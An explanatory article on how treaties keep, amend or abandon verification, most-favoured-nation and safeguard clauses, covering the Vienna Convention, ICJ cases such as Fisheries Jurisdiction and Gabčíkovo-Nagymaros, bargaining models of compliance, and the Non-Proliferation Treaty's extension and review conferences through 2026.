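# How international agreements keep verification and safeguard terms fixed or change them over time

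## What the clauses are and what treaty law says about changing them

Most international agreements on trade or weapons contain main promises and clauses about how those promises work over time. These clauses set out who may inspect whom, who must receive equal treatment, and when a government may take temporary relief from its obligations. Governments write them for the conditions that exist when they sign. When conditions change, the parties have to decide whether to keep, adjust or drop a clause. International law supplies default rules for that decision, but the parties can replace most of them with their own.

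The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It capped each alliance's tanks, artillery and aircraft and organised inspections around the two groups. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and in 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still counted them in the eastern group. Later that year the parties signed an adapted text that replaced the group limits with national ones, but too few ratified it, so the 1990 wording stayed in force.

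### The terms

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, using procedures such as declarations, inspections and remote monitoring. A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause is a promise to treat a partner at least as well as any other country. If state A has made that promise to B on tariffs and later cuts its tariff on C's steel from 10 to 5 per cent, it must give B's steel the 5 per cent rate too. An MFN clause can therefore change a government's obligations to one partner when it makes a deal with another, even though the first agreement is not amended.

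"Safeguard" has two unrelated meanings. A trade safeguard is a temporary import restriction that would normally break a government's commitments under a trade agreement, but that the agreement allows when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are keeping their commitment not to divert nuclear material to weapons.

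### Where a term sits

The default rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states negotiated in 1968 and 1969 and which entered into force on 27 January 1980. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) prints the articles in full. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, in one instrument or several, whatever it is called. The US Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* points out that this definition includes agreements in simplified form, such as exchanges of notes. An inspection right in an annex or an exchange of letters can therefore be as binding as one in the main text.

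Where a clause sits affects how the parties can change it. The main text usually holds the general promises, and changing it requires every party's consent. A protocol is a separate instrument alongside the treaty, sometimes with its own list of parties. Annexes tend to hold technical details (lists of sites, equipment, inspection procedures), and negotiators often give them a simpler amendment procedure. Side arrangements, such as an exchange of notes or an understanding between officials, are the quickest to revise. They are also the easiest to dispute, because a government may later claim that it never meant to bind itself.

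In 1960, while settling a dispute with Iceland over fishing limits, Britain wanted an assurance that it could take any future extension of Iceland's fishing zone to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The Court's 1973 judgment in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* describes the negotiations. Britain rejected an Icelandic draft of 10 December 1960, partly because it did not frame the exchange of notes as a binding agreement. A week later, Britain also asked for the agreement to be registered with the United Nations, since states cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body. Iceland accepted both points and registered the notes in June 1961. When Iceland wanted to be free of the assurance eleven years later, the form of the document gave it few grounds to dispute that it was bound.

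### Changing a term by agreement

Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a government from using its domestic law, including any new statute, to justify a failure to perform.

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the amending agreement requires the same steps of consent as the original, which for most serious treaties means signature and ratification. If a treaty has only two parties, either can block a change. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 requires that any proposal to amend the treaty for everyone be sent to all the contracting states, and it gives each state the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment then binds only the states that accept it.

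Suppose that states A, B and C have a treaty under which each may carry out ten inspections a year in each of the others. A and B accept an amendment that raises the figure to twenty, and C refuses. A and B may now inspect each other twenty times a year, but the limit between C and either of them is still ten. If D joins afterwards without declaring otherwise, the limit is twenty between D and either A or B, but ten between D and C. The amendment leaves the treaty with two verification systems, and whoever runs the inspections has to keep track of which applies to each pair of states.

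Article 41 also lets some of the parties change a treaty only among themselves. Unless the treaty expressly allows this, they must meet three conditions: the treaty does not prohibit the change, the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties, and it does not alter any provision on which the purpose of the treaty as a whole depends. Two parties could probably use this article to add inspections of each other, but it is very unlikely that they could use it to stop inspecting each other if the other parties rely on the results.

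A second route is for the parties to agree on what the existing text means. Under Article 31(3), anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The article does not require ratification, so this is often the fastest route under the default rules. Interpretation must still start from the ordinary meaning of the text, so parties can agree that "facility" includes a building nobody had thought of, but they will struggle to read "ten inspections" as twenty. In practice, the boundary between interpreting a treaty and amending it is less clear. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements* (2013), includes the modification of obligations through conduct among the informal ways in which states adjust treaties.

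The parties can also write a new treaty. A later treaty on the same subject ends the earlier one if all the earlier parties join it and either they meant it to replace the earlier one or the two cannot be applied together (Article 59). If some parties stay out, the earlier treaty continues to govern their relations with the rest.

The Convention has no quick procedure for technical updates, but its amendment rules apply only where a treaty does not provide otherwise, so the parties can agree on their own procedure. If they want a standing commission to be able to revise an inspection annex, they have to give it that power.

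| Route | What the parties do | Whose agreement it takes | Position of a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Alter the treaty's text | Each state that the new text is to bind | Keeps the old text |
| Technical change | Alter an annex or procedure by a simplified route | Whatever the treaty lays down | Depends on the treaty; the change may bind it all the same |
| Reinterpretation | Settle the meaning of existing words | All parties, by agreement or practice | Can prevent a common reading |
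| Replacement | Conclude a new treaty on the same subject | All earlier parties, if the old treaty is to end | Keeps the old treaty in its relations with the others |

### Leaving, and answering a breach

A party that cannot get a term changed may consider leaving the treaty. Article 54 allows this as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that there is no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Treaties without exit clauses are fairly common. Helfer reports that in a random sample of 142 treaties studied by Koremenos and Nau, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Most of the 142 were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more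 common in treaties with many parties.

Withdrawal also normally applies to the whole treaty under Article 44, so a government that objects only to the inspections must accept them or leave the treaty entirely. A party may drop particular clauses alone if it relies on one of the Convention's own grounds for termination, such as changed circumstances, and that ground concerns only those clauses. The clauses must also be separable, they must not have been an essential basis of the other side's consent, and continuing with the rest of the treaty must not be unjust. Inspection clauses often can't be dropped this way because they were an essential basis of consent, since many governments accept limits on their own forces only because they can check the other side's.

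Article 60 allows parties to respond to a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Whether turning away an inspector qualifies therefore depends on how central the inspection right is to the treaty. In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do the same if they agree unanimously, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. In treaties where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, such as disarmament treaties, any other party may suspend its own performance. A government cannot use Article 60 if its partners are complying and its only complaint is that a term is out of date.

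### The plea of changed circumstances

Under Article 62, a party may not end or leave a treaty because of a fundamental change in the circumstances that existed when the treaty was made, unless three conditions are met. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that remain to be performed. Even then, a party cannot use the article to end or leave a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change.

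A state that believes it meets all these conditions must still notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months before acting (Article 65). If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side may start a conciliation that ends in a non-binding report. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the plea as well established in customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice, but available only in exceptional circumstances. Two cases before the International Court of Justice show how narrow it is.

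The first case grew out of the British–Icelandic notes of 1961. Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland and agreed to withdraw its trawlers from it over three years. Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either side could take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Iceland announced a wider zone, which it later set at 50 miles, and Britain went to the Court. Iceland stayed away from the hearings, but it argued in letters and parliamentary statements that the clause on going to the Court had served its purpose. Iceland said it had accepted the clause in return for British recognition of the 12-mile zone, but by 1971 states claimed 12 miles as a matter of course, so it had gained nothing from the exchange. It also argued that fishing fleets had become far more capable, which threatened a country that depended on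 fishing.

The International Court of Justice rejected all of this by fourteen votes to one. It held that the notes had a wider purpose than the 12-mile zone, because they also gave the parties a way to test later claims. Iceland had already received its benefits under the agreement and could not now refuse Britain the benefits it was due. The two governments also disagreed about the facts on fishing technology. Britain argued that fleets had shrunk as individual trawlers improved, and that the yearly catch of bottom-dwelling fish had varied little since 1960. The Court found that it did not need to settle this dispute, because the duty to appear before a court had not become any heavier, even if the technology had changed as much as Iceland claimed. A change must make performance "something essentially different" from what the party first undertook, and this duty had not changed since 1961.

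That clause was about settling disputes and gave nobody a right to inspect, so it bears on verification only by analogy. The test in Article 62 is how far an obligation has changed, not whether it still does any good. If new technology made an inspection procedure useless but no harder to carry out, the plea would fail on the Court's reasoning. The plea would have a better chance if the procedure had become ruinously intrusive, but the other side could still argue that everyone knew the technology was changing, so the parties had foreseen the change.

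The second case involved much greater changes. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the works in 1989 and later abandoned it, citing grave risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. In May 1992 it gave notice that it was terminating the treaty. Czechoslovakia put a substitute scheme into operation on its own territory that October, and then split into two states. The International Court of Justice (1997) considered impossibility of performance, changed circumstances and material breach, applying the Convention's articles on them as customary law, and found that none of them justified Hungary's termination. According to the press release on the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the treaty was still in force and governed relations between Hungary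 and Slovakia. The Court also found that both sides had breached their obligations, Hungary by abandoning the works and Czechoslovakia by running its substitute scheme alone.

In the same judgment, however, the Court held that the two governments could agree to update the treaty, using several of its existing articles to bring in environmental standards developed since 1977. Hungary's concern for the river was not enough to end the treaty, but the treaty still required Slovakia to negotiate about that concern in good faith.

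Parties who want flexibility therefore have to write it into the treaty. The familiar tools, as Helfer lists them, are limits on duration, procedures for amendment and revision, escape clauses, and rules on suspension and withdrawal. Negotiators place most of these among the "final clauses" at the end of the text, but they do not always use all of them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight treaty regimes on arms and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty; their provisions mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. A government that expects the basis of a verification term to shift would do well to negotiate the procedure for changing the term along with the term itself, because once the treaty is in force, it will need the consent of the states that benefit from the old wording.

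## Why governments hold to terms or reopen them

Governments leave most treaty terms as they are. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 500 agreements entered into force in 2013 and governments modified another 248, when nearly 200,000 agreements and updates were in force. Legal duty explains only part of this. Governments can rarely take a treaty-breaker to court without its consent, and a judgment cannot put inspectors back into a country that has expelled them. Many political scientists therefore start their explanations with what each side expects to gain by keeping an agreement and to lose if it ends.

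### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose two governments, A and B, have agreed to limit a weapon. Each year, each either complies or cheats. While both comply, each gets a payoff of c a year. A government that cheats while the other complies gets a higher payoff, d, for one year. The other side then finds out, the agreement collapses, and both get a lower payoff, p, in every later year. Governments care less about later years than about this one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value they put today on a payoff of 1 next year. δ is lower if leaders are impatient or expect events to end the agreement soon.

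Complying for good is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1−δ). Cheating now brings d this year and p in every later year, which adds up to d + δp/(1−δ). A government therefore complies if

c/(1−δ) ≥ d + δp/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives c ≥ (1−δ)d + δp. The right-hand side is the lowest yearly payoff at which a government will still comply.

With c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so both governments comply. Each would still comply for as little as 2.6 a year. Suppose a technical advance permanently raises A's payoff from cheating to 7. Cheating is then worth 8.5 to A, so A needs 3.4 a year to comply. B still needs only 2.6, so it can give A 0.4 a year and still comply. B could make this transfer in money, by accepting a lower ceiling on its own weapons, or by sharing a technology. If A's payoff from cheating rises to 8,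 A needs 3.8 a year. The two governments then need 6.4 a year between them, but the agreement produces only 6, so no transfer can keep both complying.

| Change in conditions | A needs | B needs | Total needed (6 available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| A's payoff from cheating rises to 7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| A's payoff from cheating rises to 8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| A's payoff after a collapse rises to 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
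| Cheating stays hidden for two years | 3.56 | 3.56 | 7.12 |
| A's payoff from cheating rises to 8, but cheating stays hidden for only six months | 2.58 | 1.90 | 4.48 |

Verification matters because it affects how long cheating stays hidden. If detection takes two years instead of one, a cheater collects the higher payoff twice and even the original agreement fails. If better inspections cut the time to six months, the agreement survives a rise in A's payoff from cheating that is too large for any transfer to offset. Governments that face a new temptation to cheat can therefore sometimes tighten verification instead of paying each other to stay.

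Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time, so the "year" becomes the delay before the other side detects and responds to a violation. In his model, lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce than even ones, because the state with the worse share has more reason to cheat. A weaker state will tolerate a worse share because it would suffer more without an agreement.

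The example makes strong assumptions. Both governments know all the payoffs, can transfer them like money, and expect the agreement to have no fixed end. They always detect cheating and never mistake compliance for it. B pays the transfer at the end of each year, and only if A has complied. The collapse is also permanent, even though both sides would do better by starting again. If a cheater expects forgiveness after a few years, the threat of collapse deters it less. Fearon uses the same permanent punishment for convenience and reports that none of his main results depends on it.

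### Uncertainty about who will gain

When governments sign an agreement, they seldom know how it will divide the benefits. A deal that looks even on paper may turn out to favour one side, and it can take years to find out which. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models parties in this position, who can either let the agreement run indefinitely or limit its duration and renegotiate once they have seen how it works. The more uncertain they are about the division of benefits, the more they prefer to limit the term and renegotiate.

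In the model, renegotiating is less valuable when there is more "noise", meaning variation in results that the agreement did not cause. If one country's exports fall after a trade agreement, the cause may be the agreement or a recession, and the parties may not be able to tell which by the time the term ends. A review then would require a negotiation and teach them little. Koremenos applies the model to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties set an initial 25-year term and left the decision on extension to a later conference. She concludes that they faced the kind of uncertainty in her model and chose the solution it predicts.

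Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements from the four major fields of international relations, since many theories would fit a single treaty. Limited durations were more common where uncertainty was greater and where states were more averse to risk, and less common where they were more burdensome to use. Governments also limit the duration of agreements in very different relationships. New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2010, had an expiry date, and so does the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA).

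In the flexibility part of her 2016 book, Koremenos extends the analysis to escape clauses, withdrawal clauses, vague wording and reservations. She finds systematic patterns in notice periods for withdrawal and in how long a party must wait before giving notice, although some scholars had dismissed these clauses as boilerplate. She also argues that a limited term can make a promise more credible, because a government may be more likely to keep a ten-year promise than an indefinite one it expects to regret. Her theory implies that parties break flexible agreements less often, but confirming that would require evidence of what the parties did afterwards, which treaty texts don't provide.

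Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that theories explaining treaty terms by uncertainty leave out the partners' existing agreements with each other. Governments that already have a working agreement know more about each other and have a text to copy. If earlier agreements shape the terms of later ones, a study that omits them may attribute choices to uncertainty when the partners' shared history explains them. Both explanations could hold, since uncertainty may shape the first agreement between two governments and habit may shape later ones. But if Copelovitch and Putnam are right, a short duration in a new treaty is weaker evidence that the parties thought carefully about how fast conditions would change.

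Investment treaties are better for studying what happens after signature, because there are many of them and their contents are similar. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise fair treatment to each other's investors, and most such treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration. According to Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, states have renegotiated or terminated about 300 of more than 3,000 international investment agreements.

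Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, trace the renegotiation of investment treaties to learning. Many governments signed these treaties to attract foreign capital and found out what they had promised only when investors brought claims. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, a study of how investment treaties end, note that claims have run to billions of dollars, and that Australia's rules on plain cigarette packaging and Germany's phase-out of nuclear power both led to costly disputes. The governments could not easily have foreseen such cases when they signed.

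But arbitration also makes a treaty more expensive to keep. A government that reopens a treaty after losing a case may have learned something about its terms, or may have known the risk all along and now just want to stop paying. Governments have left nine in ten treaties alone, and their reasons are similarly hard to interpret. Some of these treaties may suit both sides, while others may never have produced a claim that tested them.

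### Bargaining over new terms

Once a party asks for a change, both sides have to agree on what should replace the old term. Fearon argues that researchers had concentrated on enforcement and neglected this stage. They had concluded that governments with a long future together should cooperate easily, since they would lose many years of benefits by cheating. Fearon agrees that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but finds that it can also make one harder to reach.

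In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one concedes, and both bear the costs of having no agreement in the meantime. Call the yearly difference between the deals s, the states' yearly costs without agreement k₁ and k₂, and the rate at which they discount the future r. The total benefit to be divided is 1 a year. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

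s / (r × (1 + k₁ + k₂ − s)).

In Fearon's example, s is 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent a year. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of settling within the first year. If the states are more patient and discount the future at only 5 per cent a year, the average delay doubles to two years, and the chance of settling in the first year falls to about 39 per cent. The better deal is worth more to patient states because they give more weight to the later years in which they will benefit from it. They also lose less by conceding next year instead of today.

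These figures come from the slowest outcome the model allows. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can make any offer and know how much each would suffer without a deal, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure how much the other would suffer, long delays can return, because each side can hold out to prove that it can withstand the wait. Real negotiators can often compromise but don't know each other's limits, so the model only partly fits them.

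Fearon describes his evidence as preliminary. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US administration's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round two decades later, they let three such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community disputed farm subsidies. He suggests that governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them, though he accepts that complexity and domestic politics also slow trade talks. He had no direct measure of how much leaders value the future, so he used the expected length of an agreement.

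The same reasoning applies when a party reopens existing terms by threatening to stop cooperating. Fearon points to trade disputes among rich countries, in which one government, usually the United States, threatened tariffs unless the others granted better market access. Less is at stake if the new terms will last for three years rather than decades, so each side has less reason to hold out and the parties should settle sooner. A time limit may therefore help governments reach an agreement, as well as letting them correct it later.

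A government's choice also depends on how powerful it expects to become. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, considers a state that expects to gain power. If it accepts terms that are hard to leave, it gives up the better deal it could demand later. It will therefore ask for a larger share of the benefits now, or for easier exit through a withdrawal clause or a sunset clause, which ends a term on a set date unless the parties renew it. In the earlier example, if A's payoff after a collapse rises from 1 to 2, A needs 3.2 a year to stay instead of 2.6. A can threaten to leave if it gets less, and B can save the agreement by giving A 0.2 a year.

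Meyer uses the argument to explain why many agreements start weak and become stricter. The other parties may prefer a weak agreement that includes the rising state to a strong one without it. But doubt about the technology or resistance in a legislature can also lead to a weak exit clause. Telling these causes apart would require records of what each government expected when it signed.

### The cost of easy renegotiation

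Making terms easy to reopen may help governments correct mistakes, but the main objection is what economists call hold-up. A party that has already spent money to comply cannot get it back, so its partner can get better terms by threatening to leave.

Suppose a government could spend 10 to convert a weapons factory to civilian use, and an agreement promises it benefits worth 16 if it does. Under fixed terms, it gains 6. But if the terms can be reopened, its partner can demand half the benefits once the factory has been converted. The government would rather keep 8 than lose everything, so it gives in and ends up 2 worse off than if it had never converted the factory. A government that foresees this will leave the factory as it is, and the partner loses too, because the factory can still make weapons.

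Investment treaties exist largely to prevent a similar problem, because a foreign company cannot move its mine or power station out of the country if the host government changes the rules. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 of these treaties to measure how long each government would remain bound if it gave notice the day after ratification. Some treaties allow exit at any time, others bind the parties for decades, and a few allow exit only during a set window and renew automatically if a government misses that window.

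Huikuri and Shim argue that governments whose companies invest abroad want to bind the host country but face a dilemma because the same clause binds them too. Huikuri and Shim expect democratic governments to accept that constraint when the host is an autocracy, since its courts and legislature are less likely to restrain it. In their data, democratic governments make longer commitments with less democratic hosts, even after accounting for other treaty features. They find no such pattern where the investors' own government is an autocracy. The results are correlations, but interviews with treaty negotiators support the same explanation.

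They also cite Koremenos and Nau, who expect longer waiting periods before withdrawal in treaties that address a commitment problem, because one state's early exit reduces what the remaining members gain. In an arms treaty, the members at risk would be those that had already destroyed weapons.

Easy renegotiation also gives governments a reason to bluff. In the earlier example, A receives 0.4 a year because its payoff from cheating has risen to 7. If B cannot observe that payoff, A could claim it had risen when it had not. B might then compensate A unnecessarily, or refuse a genuine request and lose the agreement. Some trade agreements discourage false claims by requiring a government that takes temporary relief to give something up in return.

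A party that expects a review may also put off expensive compliance until it knows the new terms, and hold back concessions that it may want to trade later. How much this matters depends on the term. Reopening a limit on weapons every year could stop governments from destroying any weapons, but doing the same with the format of a data declaration would do little harm, because complying with the old format requires no irreversible investment.

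### Inspections that reveal too much

Verification is also difficult because inspectors can learn things unrelated to compliance. During talks on a nuclear test ban, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the US envoy Averell Harriman that inspectors would no more ignore military secrets than a mouse would ignore cheese left in a room. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could gain a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains many of the failures to limit arms.

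Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In any period a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G to the arming state, compared with what it would get if caught. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. S is the value that the agreement adds for both states together, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The arming state will not cheat in secret if

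δ × (λ + τ(1−λ)) × S ≥ δλG − k.

The left-hand side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it expects to gain. With δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, inspections need about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme that has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If technical progress raises the programme's chance of success to 20 per cent, inspections need about a 31 per cent chance of detecting it. Technical progress can therefore make an existing inspection procedure inadequate even when neither side's intentions have changed.

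Security concerns limit how much detection an agreement can allow. More intrusive inspections improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point that side would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If that point came at 20 per cent in the example, an agreement would have been possible before the technical progress but not after it. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, some level of inspection would always be enough to deter cheating, however strong the temptation.

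After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it was also trying to help Iraqi opponents overthrow Saddam Hussein. Proof would have required access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces and the office protected him, so inspections could also have helped his enemies reach him. Saddam and his officials discussed this danger in recorded meetings, and almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

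Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Saddam had not feared the inspectors, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence that he feared them is strong, but it does not show that the war would have been avoided. The United States also wanted a different government in Baghdad, and it might not have left Saddam in power even if inspectors had found no violations.

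The naval treaties between the world wars are a contrasting case that also fits the theory. The great powers limited large warships at conferences in Washington and London without agreeing on any inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies and journalists could see it. The powers made no similar agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly serve a war effort. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general problem that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones. France wanted inspections of land and air forces, but Britain resisted, partly because it feared they would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

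During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union at first limited mainly what they could observe without inspectors on the ground. Talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced agreements in 1972, after reconnaissance satellites had made missile silos visible. Fearon accepts that monitoring was a real obstacle in the 1950s but thinks the terms of a deal were a bigger one. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon argues that by the time of SALT I, the main dispute was over which missiles to count and what levels to set. His account and Coe and Vaynman's fit together most easily if satellites made an agreement possible and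 the two governments then spent years bargaining over its terms.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, required inspections because mobile launchers could evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive American factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single missile production facility. It also designed a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving that facility was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

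Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending on these races better verification would have prevented.

They suggest a neutral inspector could ease the conflict by reporting only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust that inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt inspectors' secrecy, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup.

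## Expiry dates, renewals and scheduled reviews

Under the default rules of treaty law, a government that likes a term as written can usually keep it by refusing to agree to any change. If the term has an expiry date, that government must instead persuade the others to renew it. When negotiators decide how long a term will last, they therefore also decide what happens to it if the parties later fail to agree.

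### Four designs

Suppose A and B may each inspect the other's sites ten times a year, and new technology makes ten inspections too few for A. Ten inspections are now worth 2 a year to A and 4 to B. Twenty would be worth 4 to A and 3 to B, and no inspections would be worth 0 to each.

If the term has unlimited duration, B can keep its payoff of 4 by refusing the change. To get B to agree, A would have to pay it at least 1 a year, which A could afford because it gains 2 from the change.

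If the agreement is about to expire, B has to compare twenty inspections, worth 3 to it, with no agreement, worth 0. It should accept twenty inspections if it believes that A will otherwise let the agreement lapse. But A also prefers ten inspections to none, so B may refuse in the hope that A will give way. A has the stronger position because it would lose 2 from a lapse, while B would lose 4. If each waits too long for the other to give way, the agreement lapses and they lose a term that both wanted.

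A sunset clause with periodic review sets an expiry date many years away and requires the parties to meet well before it. While they negotiate, A still gets 2 a year and B still gets 4, so neither has much reason to hurry until the date is near. A review conference without expiry also has the parties meet at set intervals, but the term continues whether or not they agree. B can therefore refuse changes as safely as under unlimited duration, though it may have to explain itself to the other members.

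| Design | If the parties agree on nothing | Who has to win the others over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration | The term continues unchanged | Whoever wants a change | NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of 1994 |
| Fixed term with extension | The term ends on the set date | Whoever wants to keep it | New START |
| Sunset with periodic review | The term runs on to a distant end date, with more reviews on the way | Whoever wants to keep it, but with years in which to do so | USMCA |
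| Review conference without expiry | The term continues, without any new recommendations | Whoever wants a change | Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995 |

Negotiators can also set different dates for different terms of one agreement, as they did for the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on its nuclear material. The five promise in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Koremenos traces the treaty's initial 25-year term to uncertainty about how the benefits of this bargain would be divided. Article X called for a conference at the end of that term, in 1995, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend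 the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Their decision would bind the minority too. The article did not cover what would happen if no majority formed.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference met in New York in April 1995, the United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states feared losing their main means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, and Indonesia and several others proposed rolling 25-year periods instead. More than half of the members eventually sponsored a Canadian draft for indefinite extension, so its supporters could have won a vote. But they offered concessions to their opponents, because an extension passed over the protests of a large minority would have carried less authority.

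On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted the whole package without a vote. Along with the indefinite extension, the members agreed to:

- hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the years before each one;
- finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, start negotiations to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and make systematic efforts to cut nuclear arsenals;
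- work towards a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered to Arab states because Israel had stayed outside the treaty.

The extension was permanent, but the promises made in exchange were political and depended on governments that had already got what they wanted. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but too few of the required states have ratified it for it to enter into force. Governments have produced neither a treaty on material for weapons nor a Middle East zone. Arsenals did shrink, from 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which credits a series of treaties that includes New START. Much of that fall came before 1995 or through talks between Washington and Moscow, so it is weak evidence that the promises of 1995 worked.

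It is also uncertain whether rolling extensions would have served the non-nuclear states better. Those states could have threatened to let the treaty lapse, but many of them would have suffered if their neighbours were free to build bombs, so the threat would probably have gained them little.

NPT members have held six review conferences since 1995, but only those in 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final document. The 2000 document set out thirteen practical steps, including a clear commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, and the 2010 document contained a 64-point action plan. Both required consensus, and neither is legally binding. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) confirms that members have not agreed on a final document since 2010.

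Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the last three failures to reach consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks on a draft that had shrunk to eight pages. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put it forward because there was no consensus.

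The sharpest dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn US and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Negotiators had already dropped a good deal of text to try to save the document. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the cuts included a direct call on the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a successor to New START.

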